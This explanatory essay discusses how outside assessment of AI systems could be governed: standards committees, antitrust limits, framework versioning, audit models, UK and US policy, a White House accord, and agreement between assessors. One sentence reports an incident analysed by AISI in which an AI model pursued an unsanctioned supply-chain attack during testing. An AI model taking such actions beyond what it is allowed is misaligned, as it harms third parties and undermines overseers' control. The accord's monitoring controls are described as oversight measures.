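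The usual argument for letting developers write the rules, that only they know enough, is a good reason to include them but a weaker reason to give them the deciding votes. Developers know how they trained a model, what it did in internal tests and which safeguards slowed it down, and a committee without that knowledge could easily demand a test that measures nothing. But outsiders can learn much of this by asking for it, and AISI and METR have built tests that developers use.

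A standards committee's voting rule can let it draw on developers' knowledge without giving them control. If a twelve-member committee needs eight votes to change a criterion, five members who work for developers can together block any change, but four can be outvoted if the other eight agree. The committee could also require developers to submit objections in writing and publish its replies, leaving out any dangerous details, so that a smaller firm could see why its objection was rejected.

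Counting each side's seats isn't enough if one side can recruit more voters. In 1980, an American fire safety association was due to vote on whether its electrical code should allow plastic pipes for wiring. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel firms had followed the letter of the association's rules, but in 1988 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* that they were not immune from a claim under competition law.

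### What rivals may agree on

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, restricts agreements between rivals that reduce competition. Shared standards are often lawful because they help buyers compare products. Agreements to delay products or limit output are much riskier because cartels operate this way. Two developers therefore take less legal risk by agreeing on how to measure a model's hacking skill than by agreeing not to release a model before June.

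In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" as part of a plan to slow AI development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of firms that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was giving a personal opinion.

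OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for an antitrust waiver just to talk about safety. Several antitrust experts agreed that existing law allows rivals to coordinate on preventing catastrophes, and pointed to an earlier official statement that companies may share cyber security information. This seems the better view for shared test methods and incident reports. An agreement to slow down raises a harder question, and a body that writes standards should not discuss one in its meetings.

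As precautions, the hospitals' vendors can invite every vendor to take part, publish the minutes, have a lawyer at meetings, and discuss only the test. They should not exchange prices, customer lists or release dates, and none should have to promise to reject customers who ask for a different standard.

### Keeping a standard up to date

A claim such as "this assistant meets the hospitals' framework" is incomplete without a version number, because frameworks change. Developers' own safety policies, for example, changed often in 2025. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies, lists Anthropic's policy at version 2.2, Google DeepMind's at 3.0 and Meta's at 1.1, while xAI's has only a date. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, weakened an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate,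 so "Anthropic follows its policy" was a different claim in March than in January.

The hospitals could handle changes like this:

| Change | New version | Claims under the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording with the same meaning | 1.0 to 1.1 | Remain valid |
| A stricter threshold or a new requirement | 1.1 to 2.0 | Remain valid until a published retirement date |
| A fault that could hide a danger to patients | Emergency version | The owner warns every user and suspends affected claims until someone retests |

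If version 2.0 raises the required score for urgent handovers from 99% to 99.5%, an assistant that missed four of 500 scripted conversations, and so scored 99.2%, would pass the old version but fail the new one. An assessor can see this without another test if the vendor kept the full log. If a certificate recorded only "pass", the hospital could not tell from it whether the assistant meets the new requirement.

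Older standards offer two ways to retire a claim. When ISO and IEC replaced their 2013 standard on information security management in 2022, companies had three years to move to the new version before their old certificates lapsed. NIST is less strict with cryptographic products. It set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving approvals under its previous standard to a "historical" list. Government agencies may keep using those products in existing systems if they accept the risk, but should not buy them for new ones. The hospitals could do the same for an assistant already in use, unless the new version corrects a danger to patients.

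Change control means deciding who may propose a change, who approves it, and what record they leave. For ordinary changes, the hospitals could publish a draft, allow 60 days for comments, and list the reasons for each decision. An emergency change can't wait that long, so two named people might be allowed to issue one that lapses after 90 days unless the full committee approves it. The time limit protects vendors from an emergency rule that nobody ever reviews.

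All this needs a steady income. If three companies each pay 30% of a body's budget, any one of them can threaten to withdraw its share during an argument about a threshold. Multi-year fee commitments weaken that threat, as does a reserve large enough to run the body for a year after a member leaves. A framework whose owner has run out of money should have a published end date, because hospitals might otherwise keep citing criteria that nobody corrects.

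### Four ways to check a claim

| Who checks | What they can see | Who usually pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Almost everything, including unreleased models | Developer | Managers can overrule them |
| A paid outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows, often at one point in time | Developer | The auditor wants to be hired again |
| An embedded evaluator | Daily work, including changes between releases | Developer or a shared fund | The evaluator may become too close to colleagues |
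| A government tester | Submitted models, plus secret information about threats | Taxpayers | Limited staff, and possibly secret findings |

Self-assessment is cheap and can start before outsiders know a model exists. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that models may cause harm before release, through misuse by staff, theft, or their own autonomous actions. A check only at release would miss such harm. Internal auditors are harder to overrule if they report to the board rather than to the head of the team they audit.

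Relying parties still have good reason to want someone from outside to check developers' claims. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) judged existing external reviews to be "far from independent". The next edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), found fuller safety frameworks at five large developers, but said they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who decides. The institute campaigns for stricter controls, but anyone can check its judgements against the published frameworks.

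The best evidence on paid audits comes from Gujarat, in western India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories were instead assigned an auditor at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution.

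This is strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect what they report. But the experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gain. Pollution readings are also easier to repeat than judgements about whether a safety case is convincing. The hospitals could still copy the design by having each vendor pay into a fund that assigns an assessor at random and pays a second one to repeat part of the work.

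Embedded evaluators would see more than a visiting auditor, such as a safeguard that the company switched off between two audits. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. The commitment will be worth more if evaluators can publish findings without the company's permission and can't lose their access because of a bad report. Evaluators may also become too familiar with the company they evaluate. American bank supervisors, who have long placed examiners inside the largest banks, rotate them for this reason.

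Elon Musk has proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Rivals have the skills and a strong motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them and would learn a competitor's secrets and release plans.

Government testers don't depend on the developer for their next contract. But if the government keeps its criteria secret, the public can't tell what a pass means. Government tests can also go wrong. In October 2026, AISI published an analysis of one of its own incidents, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. An assessor that runs dangerous tests therefore needs someone to check its safety too.

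These methods cover different weaknesses, so the hospitals could combine two of them. The vendor's staff would test every new version, and an assessor from the shared fund would repeat a sample of those tests each quarter and carry out a full assessment once a year.

### The British roadmap, American bills and the White House accord

Britain has started by trying to build a profession of assessors. In its 2025 roadmap, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, with an economic value of about £1 billion in 2024. Independent assessors make up a relatively small part of the market. The department says the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to using AI disappear, an optimistic projection that would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years.

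The roadmap's first steps are a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills assessors need, and guidance on what information they should be able to see. These would help a buyer compare assessors, but a voluntary code can't stop an unqualified firm from selling audits. The government's website now labels the roadmap as the work of an earlier administration, so a firm planning to rely on it should check which parts ministers still support.

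American states have considered laws with more force. The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. Anyone doing an audit required by state law would have to enrol, and the public could report misconduct. A register makes auditors easier to trace but doesn't prove they are competent.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, went further by having the same private organisations write the standards and certify AI models against them. The state's attorney general would approve these organisations, and a developer could use its certificate as a defence if someone sued over an injury. That defence would give developers a strong reason to seek assessment, but it could also lead them to choose the least demanding certifier, and a careless certifier could leave an injured person without compensation. For the scheme to work, the attorney general would have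 to withdraw approval from weak certifiers quickly.

The main questions about Illinois SB 315, or any audit bill, are who chooses the auditor, what the auditor can demand to see, and who is told about a bad result. A law that leaves all three to the developer would add little to a voluntary audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes a further problem that no register can solve: outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest, but it is still notoriously hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to know.

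The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its subject as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company agrees to four layers of protection:

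1. controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent board committee that receives the findings and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards, so the firms being audited will help decide what an audit involves.

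Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that this leaves a serious gap. The accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An evaluator might even assess controls it had helped design.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain business from a rule requiring accredited auditors. Her description of the gap is still sound, because it fits Business Standard's account of the accord, but her remedies deserve more scrutiny. Disclosing commercial relationships costs little and would help every buyer. Accreditation might improve quality, but it would favour firms that already have it, and a small group of skilled AI testers might not be able to afford it. The hospitals could accept either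 accreditation or a good result on a practical test in which candidates look for planted faults.

### Reaching the same verdict twice

A hospital should get the same answer whichever competent assessor it hires. Assessors therefore need to use the same system version, settings, evidence and criterion. They also need a shared decision rule for turning a measurement into a pass or a fail.

In the earlier case of an assistant that misses five of 500 urgent messages, one assessor passes it because it scored exactly 99%. Another fails it because they want 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 1%. Neither has made a mistake, but whoever wrote the criterion should have specified which rule to use.

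Judgement causes further differences. Imagine that two assessors read the same 100 conversations and decide whether the assistant explained clearly what the patient should do. Both pass 85 and both fail five. Each also fails five that the other passes. They agree on 90 conversations, which sounds good, but since each passes 90% of them, they would agree on many by chance:

0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82

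Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieved:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The assessors also report the same overall score, 90%, although they agree on only five of the 15 conversations that at least one of them failed. They would therefore give a vendor two quite different lists of faults to fix.

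The framework's owner can find such problems before anyone relies on the results by having several assessors review the same file separately and asking them about every disagreement. Often the solution will be a clearer criterion, such as "the reply tells the patient to call an ambulance or speak to the nurse now". If competent assessors still disagree, the owner should publish how often, so that a hospital knows how far to rely on a single assessor's opinion.

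### Public conclusions from confidential evidence

An assessor may have to reach a public verdict from logs that contain patients' details or successful jailbreaks. Readers can't repeat the work, so the assessor has to tell them enough to judge how far to trust it. For the appointment assistant, a useful statement might read:

> We tested version 4 in March 2027 on 500 private conversations in English, against version 2.0 of the criteria. It missed one. We read every log but did not test the nurses' alert software. A shared fund paid us a fixed fee. We do no other work for the vendor. The vendor asked us to remove two technical details, and neither affects our conclusion.

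None of this reveals test questions or patients' names. A reader can see that the verdict doesn't cover Polish speakers or lost alerts, and can compare the version assessed with the one in use.

A second assessor with the same access can then recheck a random sample of the records, as auditors can with private test questions. The second assessor should come from the fund or a regulator, since a vendor could otherwise choose a friendly one. The statement should include both assessors' names and any disagreement they couldn't settle.

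The vendor should be able to ask for the removal of dangerous or private details, but not of conclusions it dislikes. If the two sides disagree about whether a request is justified, a third person with access to the evidence can decide.

A vendor could still dismiss the assessor before the report comes out. US public companies must announce within four business days that their financial auditor has resigned or been dismissed, and must describe any recent disagreements. The auditor then states in a letter whether that account is correct. A similar rule for AI assessors would reveal no test data, and the hospital would at least know to ask why the assessor left.
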